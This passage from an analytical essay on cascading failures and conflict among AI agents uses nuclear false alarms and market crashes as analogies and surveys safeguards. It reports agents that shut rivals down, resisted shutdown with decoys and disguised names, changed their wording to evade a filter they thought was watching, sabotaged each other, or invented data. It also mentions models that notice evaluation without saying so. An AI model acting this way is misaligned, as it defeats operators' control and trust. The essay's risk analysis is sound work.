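Payne's transcripts give this objection some support. He described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini, playing that leader, referred to its own "intuitive with bravado" style and called its unpredictability a deliberate tool. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, with a "dangerously high risk tolerance". The briefing GPT-5.2 had received about the other side's leader used nearly the same words, though Payne presents the description as a perceptive reading of an opponent.

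Payne replies that the models kept their own styles whichever country they led, and that the same briefings produced very different behaviour. In one scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. He adds that models imitating the Cold War would have managed their crises carefully and stopped short of nuclear use, as the real leaders did. He also had the models write down their assessments before choosing, and Claude, for example, kept to the escalation limit it had set in its reasoning.

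These replies show that the briefings did not determine what happened, but the models may still have been playing a role, since two actors can play the same part very differently. Twenty-one games are also too few to separate a model's habits from the effects of a particular scenario, and Payne acknowledges that the sample is small.

For premise 3, however, it may not matter much whether a model is acting, because an agent that plays the victim of sabotage while holding real passwords can lock out a real colleague. The important question is whether agents would play the same role during ordinary work. The codebase experiment is more informative about this than a war game because it looked like a normal programming job, though the agents may still have suspected a test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the model shows signs at significant rates of knowing that it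 is being evaluated, and does not always say so.

The same document describes an unplanned conflict among Mythos 5 agents that were solving mathematics problems. The software that launched them sometimes accidentally put several in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many agents shut down others that shared their resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves by using disguised names and decoys. Some wrongly concluded that an automatic filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them for using certain words, so they changed their vocabulary.

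Anthropic reports only one such incident, and the agents could damage nothing more valuable than each other's work. But it is probably the closest match so far to the kind of case that would support the argument, in which a small configuration fault leads agents to act against each other without incompatible instructions or a story about war. It also involved the model that made peace in 98 per cent of the codebase runs. In those runs, the agents eventually recognised one another as colleagues with different instructions, but an agent that blames a filter for its troubles does not know that there is another agent to make peace with.

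## Whether a small fault could cause a catastrophe

Premise 4 holds only if the harm is both vast and impossible to undo. The Mythos 5 agents that ended up in the same folder could destroy only each other's mathematical work, which somebody could redo. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash afterwards, whereas a government cannot undo a missile strike.

No conflict between AI agents has caused a catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from the Cold War, when small faults occurred in the warning systems the superpowers would have relied on before ordering a nuclear strike.

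### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, the computers of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. The same warning appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, software that simulated an attack for a test had got into the live display. The alarm ended because other warning systems showed no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that it took six minutes to establish that satellite data did not confirm the attack.

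Six minutes could be all the time a president has to decide whether to retaliate. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. By his account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when the aide called a third time to say that other systems showed no missiles. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, though the hour also fits an alarm on 3 June 1980, which began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.

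A failing computer chip worth 46 cents caused the June alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally 000, partly to check that the line was working. The chip replaced some zeros with 2s, so SAC's screens showed 2 incoming missiles and then 200. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off for reasons that remain unclear. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, so commanders did not escalate further, but they took about half an hour to end the alert.

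A second false alert followed three days later. In a memorandum to Carter, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that engineers had changed the computer program after the first alert so that it would recognise the error if it recurred, but the new code did not immediately identify a similar error. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, blamed wider problems, namely poor management and computers that were inadequate for the job. In 1985 GAO put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and a problem with facilities at more than $16 million, and said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

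On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile launch, then more, up to five. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the cause was sunlight glancing off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The designers had chosen a low viewing angle to keep reflected sunlight out of the sensors, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into them. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of validating such warnings, reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and took no action.

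Petrov's reasoning would have failed in the American cases, where the screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. Those alarms ended because officers had a second source of information that did not pass through the faulty component. Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently also added a backup the year after Petrov's alarm. It used a satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one of the two viewing angles would always be free of reflections.

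In each case, only one side had raised the alarm. In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own screens and set off a "chain reaction". An official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. There is no sign that such a chain reaction ever started. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm, but only five days later, after newspapers had reported it. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks that a false alarm during a crisis or a Soviet missile test might have led officials to launch bombers or worse.

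### How much a clean record shows

None of these alarms led to war, but this is only weak evidence that containment works. There were four alarms, excluding a six-second one on 28 May 1980. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a war, the probability of four safe outcomes was 99.6 per cent. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, the probability was still about 66 per cent. Four safe outcomes are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

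Survivorship bias weakens this evidence further. If a full-scale nuclear war would leave no one to study the question, anyone who does study it will find that no alarm caused such a war, whatever the odds were, so they cannot use the record to judge which figure is right. That extreme case probably overstates the problem, because some people would be likely to survive and write the history. If the chance of that were one half, the record would favour the reassuring figure by about five to four. Philosophers disagree about whether and how to make this correction.

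Selection can also make the record look too alarming, because these cases are famous for going unusually far. At the time, US command centres conferred about signals from their sensors 1,500 to 2,000 times a year, and judged that fewer than 100 of those signals were a possible threat to North America. This is good evidence that the procedures could handle ordinary signals, which came from real events outside the system. False messages from inside the computers were much rarer, perhaps two or three a year by NORAD's estimate, and nobody logged them before June 1980. The long safe record is therefore weak evidence about the kind of fault that caused the American alarms.

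### Faults that survive in weapons

Sagan treats the American alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, and says defence officials are slow to learn from such events because they blame a faulty chip or the wrong tape instead of the design. Perrow's theory is the most direct argument for premise 4. Warning systems are complex and tightly coupled, extra safeguards add complexity, and one accident that gets past the safeguards could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Most accidents in such systems, however, fall well short of that. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has applied the theory to AI.

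The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that Perrow's followers and their critics both start their analysis too late, when the armed forces are already using a system. He thinks many of the decisions that matter are made years earlier, when officials set the requirements and contractors build the software. The people who will use the software often see it only near the end, when changes are expensive. A psychologist who tested an early control panel for the Patriot air-defence system recalled that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army used the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

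In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot system failed to intercept a missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error made the system track missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but nobody hurried to install it because they did not expect operators to run the system for so long. Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, because people understood the cause and had a fix ready.

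He finds a similar gap between developers and users behind three other accidents: the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot systems firing on friendly aircraft in 2003, and the destroyer *John McCain* colliding with a tanker in 2017. He contrasts these with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where developers kept improving the planning software with feedback from its users.

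These cases strengthen premise 1, because a known fault with a ready correction still reached a battlefield. They give less support to premise 4. If better procurement would have prevented the accidents, then such accidents are avoidable. Even the worst of them killed hundreds of people, not millions. An accident could do far more harm by starting a war. Ding notes that a collision at sea could be among the most likely triggers of a military conflict between the United States and China.

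### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, has described how a "flash war", named after the Flash Crash, could begin. Automated forces react to each other faster than their commanders can follow, and a misread manoeuvre grows into a battle that neither government ordered. In the Flash Crash, one exchange could stop trading in the falling contract for five seconds, but two hostile armed forces have no authority above them that could make both pause. Each could program its own forces to pause, but a side that paused alone would be exposed, so each would want proof that the other was pausing too.

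Speed makes a feedback loop harder to contain even if the loop gain stays the same. Suppose each response is 10 per cent stronger than the move it answers. After 73 responses, the exchange is about a thousand times as intense as at the start. If governments respond once a day, this takes more than ten weeks, and diplomats have many chances to intervene. If machines respond once a second, it takes 73 seconds, so a six-minute check like the one in 1979 would come too late.

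Real forces would probably not escalate so smoothly. Ships take time to move, ammunition runs out, and governments can keep their most destructive weapons out of software's control. A flash war in which drones destroyed other drones would be a serious incident, but not a catastrophe in the sense of premise 4 unless people chose to escalate or software could release much worse weapons. The Soviet Union came close to automating the release of nuclear weapons in the 1980s. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Perimeter system could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, though a few officers in a bunker would still have had to act. No flash war has happened, so Scharre's argument depends on how closely armed forces resemble markets.

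### Catastrophe without a fault

Clifton and Stefan Torges are most concerned that capable agents will fail to strike a bargain, and removing every fault would not eliminate that danger. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that this could happen even if each system does what its developers want. He compares it to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments came close to nuclear war even though both would have considered it a moral catastrophe and would probably have preferred complete surrender.

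He doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. The two sides would still have to settle on the same bargain and interpret each other's threats, and how they interpret threats depends on what they believed beforehand. Training may leave one system inclined to take threats seriously and another inclined to see bluffs, perhaps only because it started from different random numbers. Both inclinations can be reasonable, so neither system would find a mistake in itself.

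Torges sees a human parallel in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player refuses. In one study, average offers were usually 42 to 48 per cent among Western students, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent in 15 small-scale societies. An offer that is normal in one place might therefore be refused in another. Most studies find less cooperation between people from different cultures, but he considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

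Torges argues that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could rule out a second negotiation, so the two sides might not be able to fight a little, learn from it and try again. Clifton adds that cooperation between people who use narrow but powerful AI tools could also fail catastrophically, so the danger does not depend on fully autonomous agents.

If they are right, faults may cause only a small share of any catastrophic conflicts involving AI systems. But the line between bad luck in bargaining and a fault is not sharp. If training leaves an agent inclined to see threats as bluffs, that is a fault when the developer wanted it to take threats seriously, but it is unclear whether it is one when the developer never considered the question. Both arguments apply only to agents with the means to do catastrophic harm, so limiting what agents control would reduce either danger.

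In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes a catastrophe that requires no fault or conflict. In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management because those without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. People enjoy cheap goods for years. By the time they realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

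Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep pace. Both versions end the same way. He attributes the outcome to competitive pressure, which has the same effect whichever company takes each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Changing one company, or one AI system, would therefore not be enough to prevent the outcome.

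The story shows how such a process could work but doesn't establish how likely it is. It matters to premise 4 because the same pressure could remove the slow human checks that contain cascades. Critch suggests that tight coupling also grows this way, since fixing the problems of tight connections often requires more tight connections. The fraction of conflicts that escape containment, *c* in the earlier formula, could then rise for years without anyone deciding to raise it.

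### The case for ordinary resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give good reasons to expect containment to hold. They regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, which people can keep under control without drastic measures. A system has to perform well on unimportant tasks before an organisation trusts it with important ones, and an organisation will quickly shut down one that behaves absurdly. Adoption is slow where errors have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

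Narayanan and Kapoor also think that markets and regulators can punish carelessness. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. After the Flash Crash, regulators placed new curbs on trading. Because nobody can foresee every failure, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

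This argument is persuasive for most civilian uses of AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics, yet the most plausible routes to catastrophic conflict are military. Extending trust gradually can also miss faults that only a new kind of partner will trigger, even if an agent has performed well for years on less important tasks. The Patriot's timing error similarly did little harm until operators left the system running.

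The essay itself identifies another weakness. When many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them, as computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. An accidental flaw would spread in the same way. A resilient system needs some parts to keep working when others fail, and a shared model makes that less likely.

### Would capable agents repair the fault?

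The main objection to premise 4 is that agents capable enough to be dangerous should also be able to end a pointless conflict. By definition, both sides would have been better off avoiding it, so both should want to find and repair the fault. The truces between Mythos 5 agents in the codebase experiment support this objection.

Repairing a fault can prevent a catastrophe only if the repair comes before the first irreversible act. Suppose that agents take one minute on average to find and repair a fault, that the first irreversible act comes after ten minutes on average, and that each event is as likely to happen at one moment as at any other. The repair then comes first ten times out of eleven. If the agents become ten times faster at everything, their chance of repairing the fault in time stays the same. But for an engineer who needs ten minutes on average, that chance falls from one in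 two to one in eleven.

An agent that has bound itself to carry out a threat may be unable to back down even after it discovers that a typing mistake started the dispute. Commitment races, in which agents rush to bind themselves before their rivals do, make this more likely.

An agent may also find the fault and fail to convince the other side, since a deliberate attacker would claim a malfunction too.

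A fault in the part of an agent that judges repairs is especially hard to correct. Suppose the billing agent's security check wrongly classifies the bookings agent as an intruder. The bookings agent sends the billing agent the correct timeout and proof that the original was wrong. The security check classifies the message as an attempt to weaken its defences, and better proof only makes the bookings agent look like a more skilful intruder. If both agents run on the same model, both may have this defect. The second NORAD alert in June 1980 is a modest real example of a failed repair. Engineers knew which error to look for, but their new code did not identify it immediately.

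Some disputes have no neutral fix. If two agents clash because they use different rules for dividing a prize, either could adopt the other's rule, but each solution favours one of them. They then have to bargain over whose rule to change, and they may have incompatible ideas about how to settle that too. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He accepts that sufficiently reasonable agents might agree on terms, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents.

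The mistyped timeout is much easier to fix, because changing 3 back to 30 helps both services. The objection is therefore strong for plain mistakes with an obvious correction, if the agents have time to make it and the mistake has not affected how they judge each other. Such corrections would prevent many conflicts, but that is no reason to think that *c* is practically zero.

### An estimate with invented numbers

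Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there is no set of similar past events to count, there is no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that such figures deserve little trust, but a calculation with openly invented numbers can still show which assumption affects the answer most.

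| Step | Invented fraction | Number left per day |
|---|---|---|
| Agents interact | | 1,000,000,000 |
| The interaction triggers a fault | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Other agents amplify it | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| It leads to conflict | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| The conflict escapes containment and causes a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 |

This gives about 37 conflicts a year and one catastrophe about every 27,000 years. Most people would probably accept that risk in return for useful agents.

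The last fraction could come from three safeguards that each miss one conflict in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same conflict one time in a million (100 × 100 × 100). But if the safeguards run on the same model as the agents and share the fault, a conflict that gets past the first gets past all three. Together they then miss one conflict in 100, and the expected number of catastrophes rises to about 0.37 a year, or roughly one every three years.

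The estimated rate of catastrophe is 10,000 times higher in the second case only because the safeguards are less independent. The faults are no larger or more common, and the agents are no more aggressive. If better testing removed nine-tenths of the faults, the second estimate would fall to one catastrophe in about 27 years, which is still a thousand times the rate in the first case.

Even if the safeguards share the fault in only one conflict in 100 and are independent in the rest, the estimate is one catastrophe in about 270 years, and those shared-fault conflicts account for 99 per cent of the risk. To keep the risk within double what it would be with fully independent safeguards, they could share the fault in no more than about one conflict in 10,000. To confirm this with the usual 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need to examine about 30,000 conflicts without finding a shared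 fault, which would take about 800 years at 37 conflicts a year. They could produce conflicts faster in simulation, but it would have to include the real dependencies between the agents and their safeguards.

A sceptic could reasonably object to the higher estimate, 0.37 catastrophes a year with shared faults, because most interactions between agents concern things like purchases and calendars, where no failure of containment could cause a catastrophe. If only one interaction in 1,000 involves a system that could do irreversible harm on a large scale, the estimate falls to about one catastrophe every 2,700 years. The estimate would rise again if companies and governments gave agents control of more such systems.

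## What stops a cascade

In the invented estimate of catastrophes, whether the safeguards were independent mattered more than how many faults occurred. Safeguards can act at each stage of a cascade. They can catch a fault before release, slow its growth, keep agents from mistaking it for an attack, or limit the damage once agents fight. Many come from other fields, and researchers have tried only some of them on AI agents.

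| Step | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faults survive testing | Fault injection, staged testing | Partly tested on AI agents |
| Interaction amplifies faults | Rate limits | In use with AI agents, with some bad results |
| | Automatic halts | Carried over from financial markets |
| | Exclusive, expiring rights | Carried over from distributed computing |
| Agents infer hostility | Notice of who else is present | Indirect evidence from AI agents |
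| | Channel for explanations | Partly tested on AI agents |
| | Named arbiter | Carried over from contracts |
| Harm escapes containment | Reversible actions | Carried over from software and markets |
| | Independent checks, mixed models | Tested on AI agents, with mixed results |
| | Human intervention | In use with AI agents, and already under strain |

### Planting faults on purpose

The mistyped timeout went unnoticed because nobody ran the two maintenance agents together on slow machines. Fault injection means breaking something deliberately to see how the rest of a system responds. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend doing this wherever agents hand over work or call tools. A tester can delay an answer, corrupt a result or remove a sub-agent, then record whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. Delaying the maintenance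 agents' answers by eight seconds would have exposed the lockout within minutes. A hazard analysis such as STPA can suggest which faults to inject.

Reid and colleagues advised in 2025 that organisations should test multi-agent systems in stages, each risking slightly more harm than the last. The first stage uses a sealed environment, a few agents and a short list of permitted actions. Testers add agents and permissions as they gain confidence in the controls.

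Testing language-model agents by planting faults takes many runs, because the same starting point can lead to different results. If a planted fault causes a lockout in one run out of 50, a tester needs 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the lockout at least once. A company with 20 agents has 190 pairs, so testing six faults on every pair at 149 runs each would take about 170,000 runs.

Researchers have tested groups of language-model agents by planting faults, such as Anthropic's lying scouts and the scripted betrayals in repeated games. Those experiments measured how agents respond, but they did not show that companies that test this way have fewer accidents.

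A fault planted for a test can also escape into the live system, as NORAD's simulated missile attack did in 1979. Passing results go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests against a handful of other agents but six months later competes with dozens for scarce slots.

### Limits on speed and number

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes several limits already in use or available. Anthropic caps how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate work onwards. OWASP, a software security organisation, recommends "blast-radius caps", which set in advance how much of a system one fault may affect.

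Limiting how often agents act doesn't change the loop gain, but it gives people more time to intervene. The flash-war exchange that grew a thousandfold in 73 seconds would take about 12 hours to grow that much if the forces responded only once every ten minutes.

When agents share a limit, they may fight over it. The Mythos 5 agents that shut each other down while solving mathematics problems were sharing a limit on requests. Reid and colleagues describe a milder case in which a team shares one daily pool of credits for an outside service. No agent gains by saving credits, so the pool runs out early and everyone's work stalls. Separate quotas would prevent this, though some credits would go unused.

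### The trading halts of August 2015

Automatic halts stop activity when some measure moves too far. After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced one for individual shares, called limit up–limit down. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains that it prevents trades after large, sudden price moves. If the price stays at the limit, trading in that share pauses.

On Monday 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy drove prices down before the New York markets opened. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 had already fallen more than 5 per cent below Friday's close. There were 1,278 trading halts that day. According to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, more than 80 per cent of them involved exchange-traded products. These are mostly funds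 whose shares trade on an exchange and should be worth about as much as the assets the funds hold.

Two safeguards seem to have worked against each other. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the funds' underlying securities did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of rules meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off. Without prices for those securities, traders could not easily tell what the funds were worth. Fund prices plunged, which set off the halts. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* quotes SEC chair Mary Jo White as saying that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

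This explanation is incomplete, because a fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed shares was also extremely volatile. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges made matters worse by responding at different times and in different ways. ICI, the fund industry's association, maintained that the halts worked and blamed flaws in other trading rules. ICI had an interest in defending the funds, but nobody can know whether prices would have fallen further without the halts.

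The five-second pause in the Flash Crash stopped trading in the contract at the centre of the selling. The 2015 safeguards stopped many parts of a connected market at different moments, and each stop removed information that traders elsewhere needed. Halting an agent could cause the same problem. If an automatic halt stopped the bookings agent from responding, the billing agent would assume it had crashed and restart it. The system that imposes the halt should therefore answer health checks for the halted agent and report that the agent is paused.

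Reid and colleagues propose market-style halts for agents that draw on a shared resource, starting with slower access and ending with a full pause. They would keep the trigger levels secret so that agents cannot exploit them. However, an agent that does not know the rule may mistake a halt for interference by a rival.

### One agent at a time

A lease gives one agent the exclusive right to change something for a limited time. Suppose a register on a separate machine issues leases to the maintenance agents. Each lease allows one immediate restart, and the register issues no other lease for five minutes. The night of the backup job would then go like this:

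1. At 2:00 the billing agent gets no answer within three seconds. It takes lease 41, enters "no answer to health check" as its reason, and restarts the bookings process.
2. At 2:01 the bookings agent gets no timely answer from the billing agent and asks for a lease. The register refuses and shows it who holds the current lease and why.
3. For the next four minutes the bookings process reloads its data, and no further restart adds to the load on the database.
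4. At 2:05 the lease expires. Either agent can take lease 42 if it still gets no answer.

The timeout is still wrong, and the agents may make a needless restart every five minutes until the backup finishes, but they no longer restart each other every minute. The lock also needs to expire, because if the billing agent crashed while holding a permanent lock, the bookings agent could never repair it.

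No lease length satisfies both the security rule and the earlier hazard analysis. The security rule treats three restarts within ten minutes as an attack, so leases have to last longer than five minutes to prevent that many restarts. The hazard analysis required a restart within five minutes of a confirmed crash, but if a service crashes just after a lease begins, the repair has to wait until the lease ends. The company could exempt restarts under a lease from the security rule, but an intruder who had taken over the billing agent could then restart the bookings process every five minutes without triggering the rule.

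A delayed command may also arrive after its lease has expired. The slow Enactor in the AWS outage had a similar problem, because it relied on an old check. Each machine should check the register just before it restarts anything, to confirm that the lease is still valid. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem with permissions, in which a company cuts its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

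The register adds a shared dependency. If it ran on the two services' database, it would slow down just when the agents needed it. AWS's experience with expired leases also shows that renewing many leases at once can overload a recovering system.

A lease prevents collisions but does not settle disagreements. In Anthropic's codebase experiment, leases could have stopped the agents from overwriting each other's work at the same moment, but each agent would still have wanted its own language when its turn came.

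### Correcting false beliefs about intent

The codebase agents that made peace had typically recognised that the others were following different instructions. A notice at the start could tell each agent who else has access, whom they work for and what their instructions are. The truces suggest this would help, but they are not a test of it. Some support comes from GPT-4, which forgave a defection after a sentence in its prompt warned that the other player could make mistakes. Forgiving strategies can also limit the damage when agents lack this information.

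A notice telling agents who else is present is useful only if it is true. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Many names on a list may therefore belong to a single party, unless a trusted system links each agent to a verified person or organisation. Knowing who else is present could also help agents collude.

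Agents also need a way to explain what they did. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed forms instead of free text, because an empty field prompts the receiving agent to ask a question. If the maintenance agents had to state the reason for each restart, an engineer might notice "no answer within 3 seconds" in the log. The bookings agent probably would not notice it, because its own file contains the same number.

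A communication channel does not help if agents stay silent or lie. In Payne's war games, no model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the hidden deceivers won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. A reliable record of an agent's actions is better evidence than the agent's explanation of them. Each organisation could cryptographically sign the log of its agents' actions, which would make later changes detectable but would not prove that the log was true.

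For disputes that remain after the facts are clear, Reid and colleagues suggest that contracts name an arbitrator, the standard of evidence and a period in which either side can cancel an expensive deal. They point out that this works only at human speed, so the agents also need a rule for what to do while they wait. For example, the codebase agents could stop changing the disputed files, work on something else and ask a named manager to choose the language. Many of the agents that made peace asked for a person to decide, but some had already sabotaged each other.

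An agent that benefits from delay could abuse such a rule by raising one dispute after another. A language model could arbitrate faster than a person, but it may make the same mistakes as the agents it is judging.

### Stopping, undoing and checking

Operators need to be able to stop an agent even if it resists. Some Mythos 5 agents did resist, which is a good reason to run the off switch on a system that agents cannot alter. Casper and Mindermann describe IBM's "containment ladder", which first slows an agent's use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases. Stopping a supervising agent can leave its sub-agents running, so Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown also stop the sub-agents and that every agent have a time limit.

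Stopping an agent does not repair what it has already done. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that an operator can undo each group as a unit. But undoing only one side's actions can cause new errors. If the company restored its bookings data to its state at midnight, it would lose every booking made since, while the billing service still held the customers' payments. Undoing actions across organisations is harder still, because a supplier may already have shipped the goods. A cooling-off period gives people a chance to cancel a deal before it takes effect.

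Independent checks can catch an error before anyone has to undo it. Using models from different developers should make the checks more independent, but the gain may be modest. In a study of more than 350 models that Reid and colleagues cite, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time.

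A group that mixes different models can also share a false belief. The AI Village is a public experiment with agents from several companies. In 2025, one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing which agent had created the file, and from what source, might have helped more than adding another model to the group.

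People can bring in outside knowledge, but they cannot read everything. If 45 agents each ask for approval 20 times an hour and a careful check takes two minutes, one hour of the agents' work needs 30 hours of review. According to Casper and Mindermann, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people get used to the requests and start approving them without looking. Anthropic's usage data is more encouraging, since experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

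A common remedy is to require human approval only for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. The maintenance agents' restarts would not qualify, because each one looks routine. Revoking access would, so an engineer would have received a request before each lockout. But the hazard analysis also required the agents to revoke access within one minute of a confirmed intrusion, and waking an engineer would take longer than that. The company could let an agent act first in such cases, as long as the lockout expires unless the engineer confirms it.

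Companies can also check the reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload.

### Does every safeguard add a new way to fail?

Perrow's theory suggests that adding safeguards can make a system less safe, because each one adds complexity. Going from five safeguards to ten raises the number of pairs that can interact from 10 to 45. The August 2015 halts and the maintenance agents' security rule both support this objection. AWS's engineers ended one feedback loop by switching off a safeguard.

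Because cascades are rare, most automatic halts can turn out to be false alarms. Suppose a system checks a group of agents once a minute and halts them if it detects a cascade. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the system will halt the agents needlessly about five times a year. If there is only one real cascade a year, most halts will be unnecessary, so designers have to consider both the harm needless halts do and the harm justified halts prevent.

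Some simple safeguards have worked. Separate satellites and radars exposed the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980. The five-second pause in trading probably helped end the Flash Crash. In ChatDev, a system of language-model agents, giving one agent the final say raised the success rate. A maximum price in either bookseller's rule would have kept the price of *The Making of a Fly* from reaching millions of dollars, without either seller needing to know the other's rule.

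None of these safeguards depended on a guess about why another part of the system was misbehaving, and a mistake in most of them would have done little harm. The maintenance agents' security rule did depend on a guess about intent, and its mistake locked out the only system that could make repairs. Perrow's objection is therefore most persuasive against safeguards that take drastic action on uncertain evidence. However, these are only a few well-known cases, so they cannot show how often simple safeguards fail.

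### Who can act across organisations

Many of these remedies depend on someone being able to change all the agents involved. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to the rules the agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The company with the two maintenance agents is in this position, so it can correct the timeout, run joint tests and set up a register of leases. The industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to each other by design, even within a single organisation.

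Under federated governance, several organisations follow common rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. If a payment company owned the billing agent, the bookings company could not correct that agent's timeout or read its logs. The contract between the two companies would have to require joint tests, define what counts as an emergency restart and name an arbitrator. A shared platform could hold the register of leases and halt agents.

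In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and no authority sets rules for all of them. An organisation can limit what its own agents do and refuse to deal with agents it cannot verify. But Reid and colleagues warn that no single operator can halt a cascade that spreads through shared services. Operators would have to act together, and no standards body has convened them to plan how. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its intervention interrupted other people's business.

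A company can move into a less controlled tier without noticing. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent the company does not control.

The advice for open environments is to treat every unknown agent as untrustworthy, because an agent there cannot reliably tell a coordination failure from an attack. This protects against deception, but the maintenance agents' security rule also relied on distrust, and it caused the lockout. A distrustful agent is safer if it declines a request or asks for proof than if it retaliates.

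Casper and Mindermann divide responsibility by role instead. Their report, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. This means resilience against failures that arise from interaction, such as feedback loops and cascades. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and study how errors could spread. Organisations that deploy the agents should follow those rules and test for behaviour that appears only when agents interact. The two groups are jointly responsible for system-wide controls and for tests across deployments that share models or tools.

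The report describes multi-agent practices as less mature than others. The joint duties will be the hardest to assign. Two companies may run agents on the same model without knowing about each other, so neither would think to test for a fault that appears only when their agents interact. The model's developer is better placed to run that test, but it would need to know how both companies set up their agents.
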